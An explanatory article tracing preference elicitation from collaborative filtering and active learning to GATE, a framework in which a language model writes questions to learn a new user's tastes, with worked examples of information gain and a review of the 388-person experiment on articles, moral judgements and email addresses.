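# How language models learn a new user's preferences by asking questions

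## Before 2023: telling a machine what a new user wants

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. Statisticians, medical researchers and the builders of recommendation software have worked on it for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, which are programs trained on text to continue or answer it. The model writes the questions and uses the replies to predict what the person would choose. Much of the mathematics behind these newer methods comes from the older work, and researchers still measure the newer methods against the older ones.

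Suppose someone opens a news site for the first time. The site has thousands of articles and no record of what this reader has clicked on. The reader will perhaps give it five minutes before losing patience, and the software has to use those five minutes to predict which articles the reader will want next week. Researchers call this situation a cold start, in this case for a new user. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and Pennock) applied the term to items that nobody had yet rated. The later *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both new users and new items with little or no record of past behaviour.

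The lack of a record matters because many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which compares a user's ratings with other people's and suggests what similar people liked. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs the film site MovieLens, tested three standard algorithms on old ratings to see how many ratings a new user must supply before the comparison becomes useful. According to GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, the best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat a plain average of everyone's scores on most measures, and at least four to beat an average adjusted for how generously the user rates. The weakest algorithm was still behind that adjusted average at 19 ratings. MovieLens used to require 15 ratings before it recommended anything personal, which took users more than five minutes and, according to GroupLens'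 *Onboarding new users in recommender systems*, put some people off before they reached the home page.

Much of the research is on ways to avoid asking new users questions. Zhang and colleagues sort 220 papers by where they get information instead: descriptions of the items, networks linking users and items, behaviour on other services, and more recently the general knowledge in a language model. These sources can give a decent first guess, but two new users who look alike in them will get the same guess until someone asks what they want.

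### Labelling articles, or describing a taste

A specification is whatever the reader provides to convey a preference, and the predictor is the model that uses it to judge new articles. Before 2023, the specification was usually a set of labelled examples or a written description.

In supervised learning, the reader labels each article in a batch as interesting or not, and the predictor learns from the labels. The machine does not choose the articles. Each judgement is easy, but Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, says the method usually needs hundreds or even thousands of labels. Where people already flag spam or rate films, these labels take no extra work, but a new user has not produced any. At the old MovieLens pace of 15 ratings in five minutes, 300 labels would take an hour and forty minutes, and even if headlines are quicker to judge than films, five minutes would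 not be enough. Narrow interests are even harder to learn. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, point out that if one text in a thousand belongs to the category the user wants, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no example of it, which leaves the predictor with nothing to learn from.

Pool-based active learning is more selective about which articles the reader labels. The machine holds a fixed stock of unlabelled articles, picks the one whose label should be most useful, asks the reader to label it, retrains the predictor and picks again. Lewis and Gale used a rule they called uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts that the current predictor puts closest to a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the category. On a stock of 319,463 news-agency headlines, the rule cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by as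 much as 500-fold. In an example from Settles, a program learning to separate baseball messages from hockey messages was right 81 per cent of the time after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling, compared with 73 per cent with random picks.

Both results concern topics, on which labellers mostly agree, so they are little evidence of how fast a machine can learn one person's taste. The procedure also needs examples to start from. Lewis and Gale began every run with three known examples of the category, because otherwise the program may sample at random for a long time before it finds one. The reader can also judge only what is in the stock.

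From about 2020, readers could instead write a short paragraph about what they like, and a language model would take this user-written prompt as its instructions. The reader doesn't need to label anything and can mention any preference, but has to think of everything relevant. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy articles about tennis. This person may follow the professional circuit, or may want to improve their own serve. Because they know which they mean, they have no reason to notice that the sentence fits both. Labels can be ambiguous too. A reader who marks a few tennis articles as interesting may or may not also enjoy tennis-themed satire.

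Asking "Do you play?" would mostly settle whether the reader is a player or a fan, but a prompt is a one-way message. An active learner can query the reader, but only with articles from its collection. It could therefore tell a player from a fan only if the collection included both a coaching article and a match report, and the selection rule happened to pick them.

### Working out what a question is worth

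The idea of scoring a question before asking it comes from statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed judging an experiment by how much it adds to what the experimenter knows, using a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. The same mathematics applies when the experiment is a question and the outcome is a user's reply.

Let θ stand for the user's preferences, which the system does not know. The prior, p(θ), is the probability that the system assigns to each possible θ before it hears an answer. Once a question q has brought an answer y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities after the answer:

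p(θ | y, q) = p(y | q, θ) · p(θ) / p(y | q)

Here p(y | q, θ) is the chance that a user with preferences θ would give the answer y. The denominator is the chance of y averaged over the prior, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shannon entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains:

H[θ] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability and highest when every possibility is equally likely. An answer is informative to the extent that the posterior has lower entropy than the prior. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the system cannot choose questions by the drop itself. The way out, which *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) sets out, is to average over the answers that the prior makes likely. The result is the expected information gain:

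EIG(q) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, q]

E_y is the average over possible answers, weighted by their probability. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces this criterion to Lindley and notes that it equals the mutual information between the preferences and the answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the news site expects four equally likely types of reader: one follows professional tennis, one wants to play better tennis, one reads about science and one reads about finance. The starting entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. "Do you want to improve your serve?" singles out one type. A yes, which has a one in four chance, removes all uncertainty. A no leaves three equally likely types, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits. "Do you come here mainly for sport?" splits the types two and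 two. Either answer leaves 1 bit, so this question gains 1 bit and the formula ranks it higher.

People misread questions and click the wrong button. If one answer in ten is wrong, a yes to the sport question no longer rules out the science and finance readers. The probability of each tennis type rises to 0.45 and each of the other two still has 0.05, which leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty.

| Question | Chance of a yes | Bits left after yes | Bits left after no | Expected gain |
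|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles out one type | 0.25 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| Splits two and two | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Singles out one type, one answer in ten wrong | 0.30 | 1.21 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| Splits two and two, one answer in ten wrong | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

The even split is still the best choice, but errors remove almost half its value. With perfect answers, the sport question and a second one that divides each pair would identify the reader exactly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the same two questions leave 0.94 bits of uncertainty, nearly half of what the site started with. A system that treats every answer as correct will therefore stop asking too early and be overconfident.

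Sometimes the user cannot answer the question. Rashid, Albert and colleagues encountered this problem in *Getting to Know You* (2002), when they compared ways of choosing films for new MovieLens members to rate. They observe that a food recommender should not ask whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because nearly everyone does. By that reasoning, the best films to ask about are those that divide opinion, which have the highest entropy in past ratings. In a pilot, this rule was unusable because two people each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they had seen. The researchers therefore multiplied a film's entropy by the chance that the newcomer can rate it, so a question worth one bit counts as a tenth of a bit if only one user in ten can answer it.

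Rashid and colleagues then tried several rules on the live site, where 351 people signed up over ten days and 49 gave up partway. Those who finished went through an average of 1.9 pages of ten films when the site showed the most popular titles first, and 4.0 pages when it weighed popularity against entropy. The site's existing method, a mostly random selection, took 7.0 pages, but this comparison is rough because its users had declined to try an experimental method. Films that are easy for a user to rate can also reveal little about that user's tastes. In a simulation on stored ratings, a rule that picked films similar to those already rated let users rate 57 films, yet the predictions were about as accurate as those from eight ratings of random films. The researchers suspect that the rule kept choosing films too much alike, such as more Star Trek films for a Star Trek fan.

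### Questions in the service of a decision

Lindley's measure counts all the knowledge a question is expected to provide, whether or not it helps with a decision. A doctor advising a patient needs only enough knowledge to recommend the right treatment, and computer scientists built that aim into the choice of questions around 2000. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the idea to prenatal testing, where the available tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends on how a woman weighs that risk against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The program started with a prior based on the recorded preferences of 51 other pregnant women. At each step, it asked the question that would most improve the expected quality of its recommendation and updated the probabilities based on the answer. It stopped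 once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation fell below a set threshold.

The model had 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. With the stricter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0. The answers came from preferences already on file, so the test left out the confusion and fatigue of a live interview, but it showed how much a good prior can shorten the questioning.

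Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, found that a program that chooses one question at a time can stop too early. If no single answer could change its recommendation, every question scores zero, even when two answers together would change it. Boutilier therefore planned the whole sequence of questions, with a penalty for each question and a known rate of wrong answers. The resulting plan is an elicitation policy, a rule that chooses the next question based on the answers so far. Scoring questions by expected information gain avoids stopping early for this reason, because any question whose answer depends on the user's preferences carries some information. But a system that uses it to choose one question at a time still doesn't account for how later questions could build on the answer, and planning further ahead soon takes too much computation to do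 exactly.

### From preferences to choices

Four reader types are enough for an illustration but not for real tastes, which vary by degree. The usual remedy is to make θ a list of weights, one for each feature that an article might have, and to connect the weights to behaviour with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use it in this form:

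p(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b))

The left side is the probability that the user picks option a over option b. The function φ represents an option's features as a list of numbers, such as 1 if an article gives playing advice and 0 if it does not. The product θ·φ(a) multiplies each feature by the user's weight for it and adds the results to give the article's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. If a reader has a weight of 2 for playing advice and 0.5 for tournament news, a coaching article scores 1.5 points more than a match report, and the predicted probability that the reader will choose it is 82 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent.

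The formula predicts the user's choices and supplies the term p(y | q, θ) in Bayes' rule, so each comparison the user makes shifts probability towards the weights that make that choice likely. It also allows for error, since a user may pick the lower-scoring article, most often when the scores are close.

It also assumes that each feature adds to the score separately, so it can't represent a reader who likes short articles and likes science but finds short science articles shallow, unless someone adds a feature for the combination. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) notes that active learning from paired choices commonly assumes that preferences stay the same during the questioning, that the model has the right form, and that answers contain little noise. In the paper's simulations, carefully chosen comparisons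 did about as well as random ones when the model's form was far from the one that generated the answers.

A more basic requirement is that φ exists before the first question. Handa and colleagues observe that the earlier Bayesian methods assume the features are known and that anyone can read them off an example. In the prenatal study, the attributes and outcomes came from a decision model that specialists at Stanford had already built. Nobody had built such a model for the tastes of news readers. If the list of features contains "tennis" but nothing about wanting to play better, the system cannot distinguish the two tennis readers, however many good questions it asks.

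Methods that work from examples do not need a hand-made list of tastes, but they do need a supply of examples. For news, Li and colleagues could use a public collection of 160,000 articles. No such collection was readily available for their other two tasks, moral judgements about stealing bread and rules for valid email addresses. A program that wrote its own examples would have solved this problem, and researchers had thought of this early on. Settles describes a 1992 attempt by Baum and Lang in which a program composed images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. Lewis and Gale considered the same idea for text in 1994 but decided against it, because text written by a learning program would probably make no sense to the person labelling it.

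## October 2023: a language model writes the questions

By 2023, Lewis and Gale's objection to generated text no longer held, because language models could write headlines, summaries and questions that anyone could follow. A program could therefore question a user without a stock of examples. That October, Li and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and the AI company Anthropic published a framework that uses this ability, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In GATE, a language model writes each question based on the answers so far, and a language model then predicts the user's choices from the whole exchange.

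A "task" here is one person's way of judging cases. Li and colleagues write it as a function f that takes a case x, such as an article, and returns that person's judgement y. Recommending articles to Pat is a different task from recommending them to Avery, because the two may judge the same article differently. Eliciting the task means learning enough about f to imitate it on articles the user has not yet seen.

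### The empty corner of the grid

Li and colleagues sort methods by how interactive and how flexible they are. An interactive method can base its next question on the last answer, while a passive one receives all its information at once. An example-based method asks the user to label particular cases, while a free-form one accepts instructions, explanations or anything else the user can put into words.

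| | Example-based | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning | User-written prompt |
| Interactive | Pool-based active learning | GATE |

Before GATE, no method filled the bottom right corner. A reader could write in a prompt that they wanted a better serve, but they would not be asked about it if they left it out. Optimal experimental design, a statistical tradition going back to Lindley, can construct a query instead of choosing one from an existing set. Li and colleagues treat optimal experimental design as a generalisation of active learning, so it belongs in the bottom left corner.

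The grid does not separate the methods cleanly. Generative active learning, one form of GATE, asks the user to judge invented examples, which sounds example-based, but it counts as free-form because the user can reply with a reason or a qualification. In the experiment, though, participants who labelled real articles typed into the same kind of chat window and were also invited to answer naturally. In practice, the main difference between these two methods is whether the articles come from a model or from a collection.

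### What a good specification would minimise

A long questionnaire may tell a system a great deal and also wear the user out. Li and colleagues put both concerns into one objective, which an ideal way of asking would minimise:

E_{H_f} E_{s∼ℰ(H_f)} [α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s))]

H_f is a human user whose preferences are the function f. ℰ is the elicitation policy, and s is the specification it produces by interacting with that user. In GATE, s is the transcript of questions and answers. C(s) is the cost of producing s, such as the number of words the user typed. f̂(s) is the predictor that the system derives from s to approximate f.

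A, which Li and colleagues call the alignment distance, measures how far the imitation is from the original, so a low value is good. It could be, for example, the average gap between f(x) and f̂(x) over many cases. The weights α and β set how much effort matters compared with error. The two plain E's outside the brackets are averages. The inner one is taken over the specifications that the same user might give, and the outer one over users.

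Suppose a reader wants the first two of four articles, so f is 1, 1, 0 and 0. After a 40-word answer, the predictor gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These differ from f by 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so A, the average difference, is 0.275. After a ten-word answer, A is 0.35. With β at 1 and α at 0.001 per word, the long answer scores 0.04 + 0.275 = 0.315 and the short one scores 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the long answer is better here. If α is 0.005, the scores are 0.475 and 0.40, and the short answer is better.

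The right value of α depends on the setting. Li and colleagues did not need to choose one for their experiment, because they gave every participant the same five-minute limit and compared how well the predictors did. Five minutes of writing can be harder than five minutes of answering yes-or-no questions, so they also asked participants how mentally demanding the session had been.

### How the loop runs

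OpenAI's GPT-4 did both jobs, writing the questions and making the predictions. For the news reader, the procedure goes like this:

1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains a description of the domain (the aim is to learn what topics this user likes to read about), the transcript so far and instructions for writing the next query.
2. The model writes one query and nothing else.
3. The user answers in their own words, and the program adds the query and the answer to the transcript.
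4. The program returns to step 1 until the five minutes are up.
5. For each new article, a different prompt gives the model the finished transcript and the article. It asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the user would be interested.

Only the text in the prompt changes during this loop, whereas pool-based active learning retrains its predictor after each label. The loop also doesn't need φ, the list of features that the older Bayesian methods required before the first question. If a reader mentions a serve, the predictor can use that word from the transcript even though nobody listed it as a feature beforehand. The drawback is that there is no number to look up for how much weight the system gives to playing advice.

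Since the transcript is ordinary text, one model can ask the questions and another can make the predictions. Li and colleagues later paired GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open-source model, and tried each in both roles. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. The transcript is empty at the start, so everyone who gets the same type of query should see much the same first question, and later questions differ between people only after their answers do.

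The short instructions for writing a question tell the model to produce the one that will reveal the most beyond what the user has already said, and to address a different aspect from the earlier questions. The question should be bite-sized and clear to a non-expert, with any jargon explained. A separate prompt for inventing examples calls for an informative "edge case" and includes a sample, an article about must-have gadgets for 2023. It also requires a new aspect each time, but has no rule about length or jargon.

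In the article task, every prompt for writing queries includes a note that people's interests are broad, with instructions to favor breadth over depth and not to treat any answer as complete. The prompts for the bread and email tasks leave this out, presumably because those subjects are narrow.

Asking about a broad range of topics keeps the model from spending five minutes on tennis after the user mentions it, but it can also cut short a useful line of questioning. In an illustration from Li and colleagues, the user says they play tennis and read a lot about it, and the model next asks whether they like other sports, not whether they read about technique or tournaments.

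In the prediction prompt, Li and colleagues instruct the model to give only a number, and to make its best guess if it is uncertain. They had first asked for a yes or no, but in those pilots the model gave the same answer for every case in the test set, perhaps because its threshold for answering yes was too high or too low.

### Three kinds of query

Li and colleagues tried three types of query and gave each participant only one. A hypothetical reader can illustrate how the types differ. This reader plays tennis at a local club and wants a better serve, but finds professional matches dull. They also cook most evenings, like recipes more than essays about food, and never read about finance.

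In generative active learning, the model writes an example for the user to judge. One was an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine: Mixing Cultures and Flavors". The imagined reader says no because it sounds like an essay. But a no could also mean that the reader dislikes all food writing, or only fusion cooking, so the predictor may wrongly conclude that the reader wouldn't want recipes either. Adding "I'd read it if it had recipes" would give the predictor the missing reason, but the query calls for only a yes or no.

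Invented examples are most useful when a preference depends on details. Once tennis has come up, the model can invent an article on second-serve drills and another on a Wimbledon final, even if no collection contains them. A reader who wants only the drills probably plays tennis. Concrete cases can also prompt users to draw their own distinctions. In the bread task, the model described someone stealing from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant replied that they probably wouldn't object to that, but stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem.

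Each invented article comes with a website name, a title and a description, so the user has to read a fair amount to give an answer about one article. The model also has to guess at topics until it finds one that matters to this reader, and five minutes may not be enough to reach an interest such as tennis.

A generative yes-or-no question can cover a whole subject. Li and colleagues give the example of asking whether the user enjoys reading articles about health and wellness. The user can read the question in seconds and answer it in one word, and the answer applies to many articles. But people often like only some of the articles on a subject. The tennis player would read about a sore elbow and skip anything on meditation, so yes and no are both partly wrong. Some participants had the same difficulty. When the model asked one of them about politics and current events, they replied that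 they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles.

A bare yes or no also conveys at most one bit of information, and telling apart the four reader types in the news-site example takes two. The chat window let users add a few words, which can convey more than one bit.

Generative open-ended questions don't have this limit. The example question is what hobbies or activities the user enjoys, and why. The imagined reader might type, "I play tennis twice a week and I'm trying to fix my serve. I cook too, mostly quick things." This gives both the sport and the reason for the interest, which would be enough to show immediately which of the four types the reader is. The reader also mentions cooking, which the model had no particular reason to ask about.

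The question is about hobbies, but the system has to predict reading, and plenty of people enjoy cooking without ever reading about it. The predictor has to infer reading interests from hobbies using whatever the language model has learned about people in general. The answer also leaves out finance, and it doesn't show whether the reader dislikes the subject or just didn't think of it. The reader had to think and then type about twenty words, and a less talkative person might have written only "sport". Li and colleagues recognise that open questions can be too broad or too hard to answer, and they told participants they could skip any that were overly broad or made them uncomfortable.

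Open-ended answers give the model something to follow up on. In one exchange that Li and colleagues reproduce, the model asked a participant about online communities. The participant named Reddit and said they wouldn't like a feed that was too generic. The model then asked which Reddit forums they visited and which discussions there they found most engaging.

Mixing the three types would probably make sense, for instance by starting with hobbies and then using invented articles to check the details. GATE has no rule for mixing them, since the researchers fixed the type in advance. The system in *GUIDE* (2026) compares questions of different types at every step and asks the one with the highest expected information gain.

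### The conversation that went off course

In early experiments, Li and colleagues also let users talk freely with the model. They dropped this version because the model sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. Restricting the model to one type of query reduced these problems. The final instructions told participants not to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, because it couldn't respond to them.

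The restriction did not fully solve the problem. In one session, the questioner was Mixtral, which had the same prompt as GPT-4, including the instruction to go for breadth. The participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction in the first answer, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to change the subject to running, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in, among other things, post-apocalyptic scenarios.

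Later research on long conversations helps explain why the fixed format works better. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models tasks such as writing code, with a simulated user revealing each task piece by piece. The 15 models they tested averaged 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when the whole task came in one message. The models tended to attempt a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. A GATE questioner has less opportunity to do this because its prompt asks only for a question. It also receives the whole transcript in a single prompt each time.

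Newer models still have the problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them and found that accuracy fell from 92 to 55 per cent when the user spread a task over several turns. Even in a single message, accuracy was 84 per cent when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. These tasks had correct answers, unlike questions of taste, so the comparison with GATE is loose. But people also correct themselves in interviews. If a reader says they like match reports and later takes it back, both statements stay in the transcript, and the predictor may give weight to the wrong one.

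Free conversation has since become more practical, with some planning. Anthropic uses its model Claude to interview people for research. Claude drafts an interview guide, researchers revise it, and Claude then conducts each interview, adapting its follow-up questions to the participant. According to Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it had collected responses from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages. Those interviews were about people's visions for AI, so they don't show whether a free conversation would predict someone's choices better than GATE's fixed formats do.

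### No measure of uncertainty

GATE prompts a language model to ask the most informative question, but does not calculate which question that is. It does not set a prior over types of reader, update it to a posterior after each answer, or compute the expected information gain of a question. The model may choose well, but it produces no score for comparing its question with the alternatives.

The predictor's probabilities do express a kind of uncertainty, since 0.5 means that the reader is as likely to like an article as not. But the questioner never receives these probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives a probability near 0 that the tennis player would like articles on finance, and near 0.5 for match reports. A question about match reports would then be more useful, but the questioner may still ask about finance.

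Nothing optimises the objective either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts contain no values for α or β and no way to calculate C or A. Asking for bite-sized, informative questions is a rough substitute for limiting the user's effort and improving accuracy, but the model has no instructions for balancing the two.

GATE asks questions for five minutes, even if a reader's answers stop helping after two. It has no stopping rule like the prenatal-testing program's, and it writes one question at a time without planning later ones.

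Li and colleagues suggested combining free-form questions with explicit measures of uncertainty, and Handa and colleagues did so in 2024. Other researchers trained models to ask better questions. Plain prompting remains a baseline. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a model given much the same kind of instruction, to ask one clear, concise question per turn. This is a reasonable baseline because GATE's open-ended questions did at least as well as every older method tested in the original experiment with 388 people.

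## The first experiment: 388 people, three tasks

Li and colleagues compared GATE with the older ways of conveying a preference in an experiment with 388 people. Each person used one method on one task for up to five minutes, then answered yes or no to every case in a test set they had not seen. GPT-4 predicted those answers from what the person had supplied earlier. The researchers publicly registered their design and analysis, a practice meant to stop people from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

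The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned an average of $12 an hour. For the email task, the researchers also recruited from several computer science programmes at US universities.

### Articles, bread and email addresses

The three tasks are difficult in different ways. In the article task, tastes involve trade-offs. A reader may like both short articles and current affairs without knowing which matters more. The test set had 16 articles from popular online newspapers and magazines. Participants saw each article's website name, title and a one-paragraph description, and said whether they would like to read it.

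The moral task was about when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. People often can't name the features of a situation that sway them, so the task tested whether questions can bring those features out. The researchers wrote 28 short situations, including one where the thief is hungry and one where the thief is taking back their own stolen bread. They drew on several different moral theories, including utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rules.

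In the email task, participants judged whether each of 54 strings of text was a reasonably well-formed email address. The strings were based on an internet standard and included unusual characters, foreign letters and very long names. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the participant's opinion, regardless of the standard. The instructions stressed that the study was about intuitions, not the official rules.

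| Participants per method | Articles | Bread | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | 31 | – | – |
| User-written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Generative active learning | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Generative yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Generative open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| All methods | 183 | 121 | 84 |

Li and colleagues kept the test sets small so that every participant could label every case. The participants made nearly 11,000 judgements in total, but these were not all independent. A reader who dislikes sport will reject every sports article, so that reader's 16 answers count for less than 16 answers from different people. The strength of a comparison between two methods therefore depends mainly on the number of people in each group, which was between 19 and 31.

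### What GATE had to beat

GPT-4 made the predictions for every method, so the experiment compared specifications, not predictors. This helped the older methods, because GPT-4 could use its general knowledge to infer a reader's other preferences from a few labels. A classifier trained from scratch on one reader's labels would have had little data after five minutes.

For supervised learning, participants labelled articles drawn at random from the public collection of 160,000 until their time ran out. For pool-based active learning, the researchers sorted the collection into 15 clusters with Sentence-BERT, a model that converts texts into lists of numbers whose similarity a program can measure. The program then asked about an article from each cluster in turn. This guarantees variety, but the order of the clusters doesn't depend on the answers. A reader who rejects an article about the stock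 market will still get another from the same cluster in the next round.

Uncertainty sampling, the rule Lewis and Gale used, would have taken the answers into account. Li and colleagues point to earlier research that found little difference between sampling rules when a language model reads the labels, and their own trial with simulated users gave the same result. That is a reasonable defence, but no real person in the experiment used an active learner that adapted to their answers. The researchers tested both label-based methods only on articles, the one task with a ready collection of examples.

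Participants who wrote a prompt had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in a short paragraph. Their instructions were to be as detailed as possible, so that someone else could read the text and make the same judgements. Everyone in the study knew that a test would follow. A visitor to a news site has less reason to be thorough, and would probably write a shorter prompt and give shorter answers.

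In the last comparison, with no elicitation, GPT-4 guessed each answer without any information about the person, relying on what people in general tend to like or believe. If everyone agreed, these guesses could be as accurate as any others, and asking questions would be pointless. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much the participants' answers varied. They found an average entropy of 0.77 bits per test case, which is about what a case has when a little over three-quarters of people give the same answer. Some cases divided people almost evenly and others hardly at all, so a questioner had a fair amount to find out.

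### Scoring the predictions

The main measure is p(correct), the probability that the predictor assigns to the answer the participant chose. If GPT-4 assigns a probability of 0.8 to a participant wanting to read an article, p(correct) is 0.8 if the participant says yes and 0.2 if they say no. Each participant's score is their average p(correct) over the test set.

In the earlier example of alignment distance, the predictions were 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for a reader who wanted only the first two of four articles. The values of p(correct) are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.725. This is one minus the distance of 0.275, so the two measures carry the same information, except that a higher p(correct) is better, whereas a lower distance is better.

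Li and colleagues subtracted the score that GPT-4 achieved with no information, which leaves the gain from elicitation. They calculated this gain after each minute, using only the part of the transcript that existed by then, and plotted it against time. The headline result for each method is the area under this curve. Two invented methods show why speed matters:

| Minutes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
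|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Slow method | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both methods end with a gain of 0.10, but the fast one has a larger area because most of its gain comes in the first two minutes. Dividing each area by five minutes gives an average gain of 0.08 for the fast method and 0.05 for the slow one. The area is a sensible measure for a website whose visitors may leave at any moment.

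In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues say they left out the time participants spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond. The curve for a session with a minute of waiting therefore ends at four minutes, and they extended its last value to five. They do not explain how they scored a half-written prompt. If a prompt counted only once submitted, someone who took four minutes to write one would score nothing for most of the session, and the area under the curve would make prompts look worse than they are.

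p(correct) also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a reader would enjoy seven out of ten tennis articles, and nothing in the transcript shows which seven. A well-calibrated prediction is 0.7 for each, which earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Predicting 1 for all ten earns 0.70. Li and colleagues preferred probabilities to yes-or-no predictions partly to capture uncertainty, but a method can raise its score by making GPT-4 more confident without making it better informed.

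### Articles: open-ended questions did best

Li and colleagues published the scores as bar charts, without a table of values. A 2023 VentureBeat story, *How can AI better understand humans*, put the improvement at about 0.05. The story also wrongly says that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4, so the figure is only a rough guide. A gain of that size would mean, for example, that the predictor gave the right answer a 65 per cent chance on average instead of 60 per cent.

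Li and colleagues used permutation tests to decide whether a difference was real. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the participants between two groups and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed. The researchers called a difference significant if this happened less than 5 per cent of the time. They compared every type of GATE query with every baseline, making 15 pairs across the three tasks. Even if all the methods were equally good, 15 tests at this threshold would produce 0.75 false positives on average, so a single significant result is weaker evidence than several that agree.

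Several results on articles do agree. Open-ended questions were significantly better than random labels, labels from the 15 clusters, and user-written prompts. All three types of GATE query were also significantly better than no elicitation.

Open-ended questions probably beat labels because the 16 test articles came from many subjects, and one answer about hobbies can cover several of them. The advantage over prompts is more surprising, since people who wrote prompts could also mention anything they wanted.

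The participants' own ratings suggest that they left things out. Before the test, people who had written a prompt about articles rated how comprehensively they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average. After they saw the 16 articles, the rating fell to 3.9. The ratings are not perfectly comparable, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and the later one asked specifically about the issues that the test cases raised. But the drop fits the idea that people don't notice gaps in their own descriptions until something reminds them. For example, a reader who writes about tennis and cooking may also have clear views on space travel but not think to mention them.

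### Bread: better than nothing, but not shown to beat a prompt

In the moral task, all three types of query again gave significantly better predictions than no elicitation, but none was significantly better than a prompt. The 2025 paper describes open-ended questions as matching prompts here, although the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

In the preprint, Li and colleagues report that yes-or-no questions scored higher than prompts on this task, but that they had too few participants to tell whether the difference was real. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, groups of 30 people have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. At that size, the average person in the better group would score higher than roughly three-quarters of the other group. A smaller advantage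 could be useful in practice and still go undetected.

The advantage could also be smaller, because the subject is narrow and a person can say most of what they think about stealing bread in one paragraph. People who wrote prompts lowered their ratings of their coverage only from 5.4 to 4.8 when they saw the test situations.

Some of the questions were also poorly chosen. In one published exchange, the model asked a participant how they viewed the role of societal systems in creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal. The answer would do little to help predict what the person thinks of someone who steals back their own loaf. A simpler yes-or-no question drew a more useful answer from another participant. Asked about stealing bread when they could afford it but the shop was closed, this person said no because it would mean damaging the shop, a reason the predictor could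 apply to other cases.

In the moral and email tasks, participants reported that GATE raised more issues they had not thought of than it did in the article task. But in the moral task, the new issues did not lead to a measurable advantage over prompts, since a question can make someone think without making their later judgements easier to predict. Li and colleagues call their moral task very simplistic, and later studies have asked about more complicated moral choices.

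### Email: prompts did slightly worse than asking nothing

On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly less accurate with a participant's written description than with no information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be noise, but they also found that some participants didn't follow the rules they had described. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted an address ending in .edu. A predictor that relied on the description would get this case wrong, while one with no description would probably get it right.

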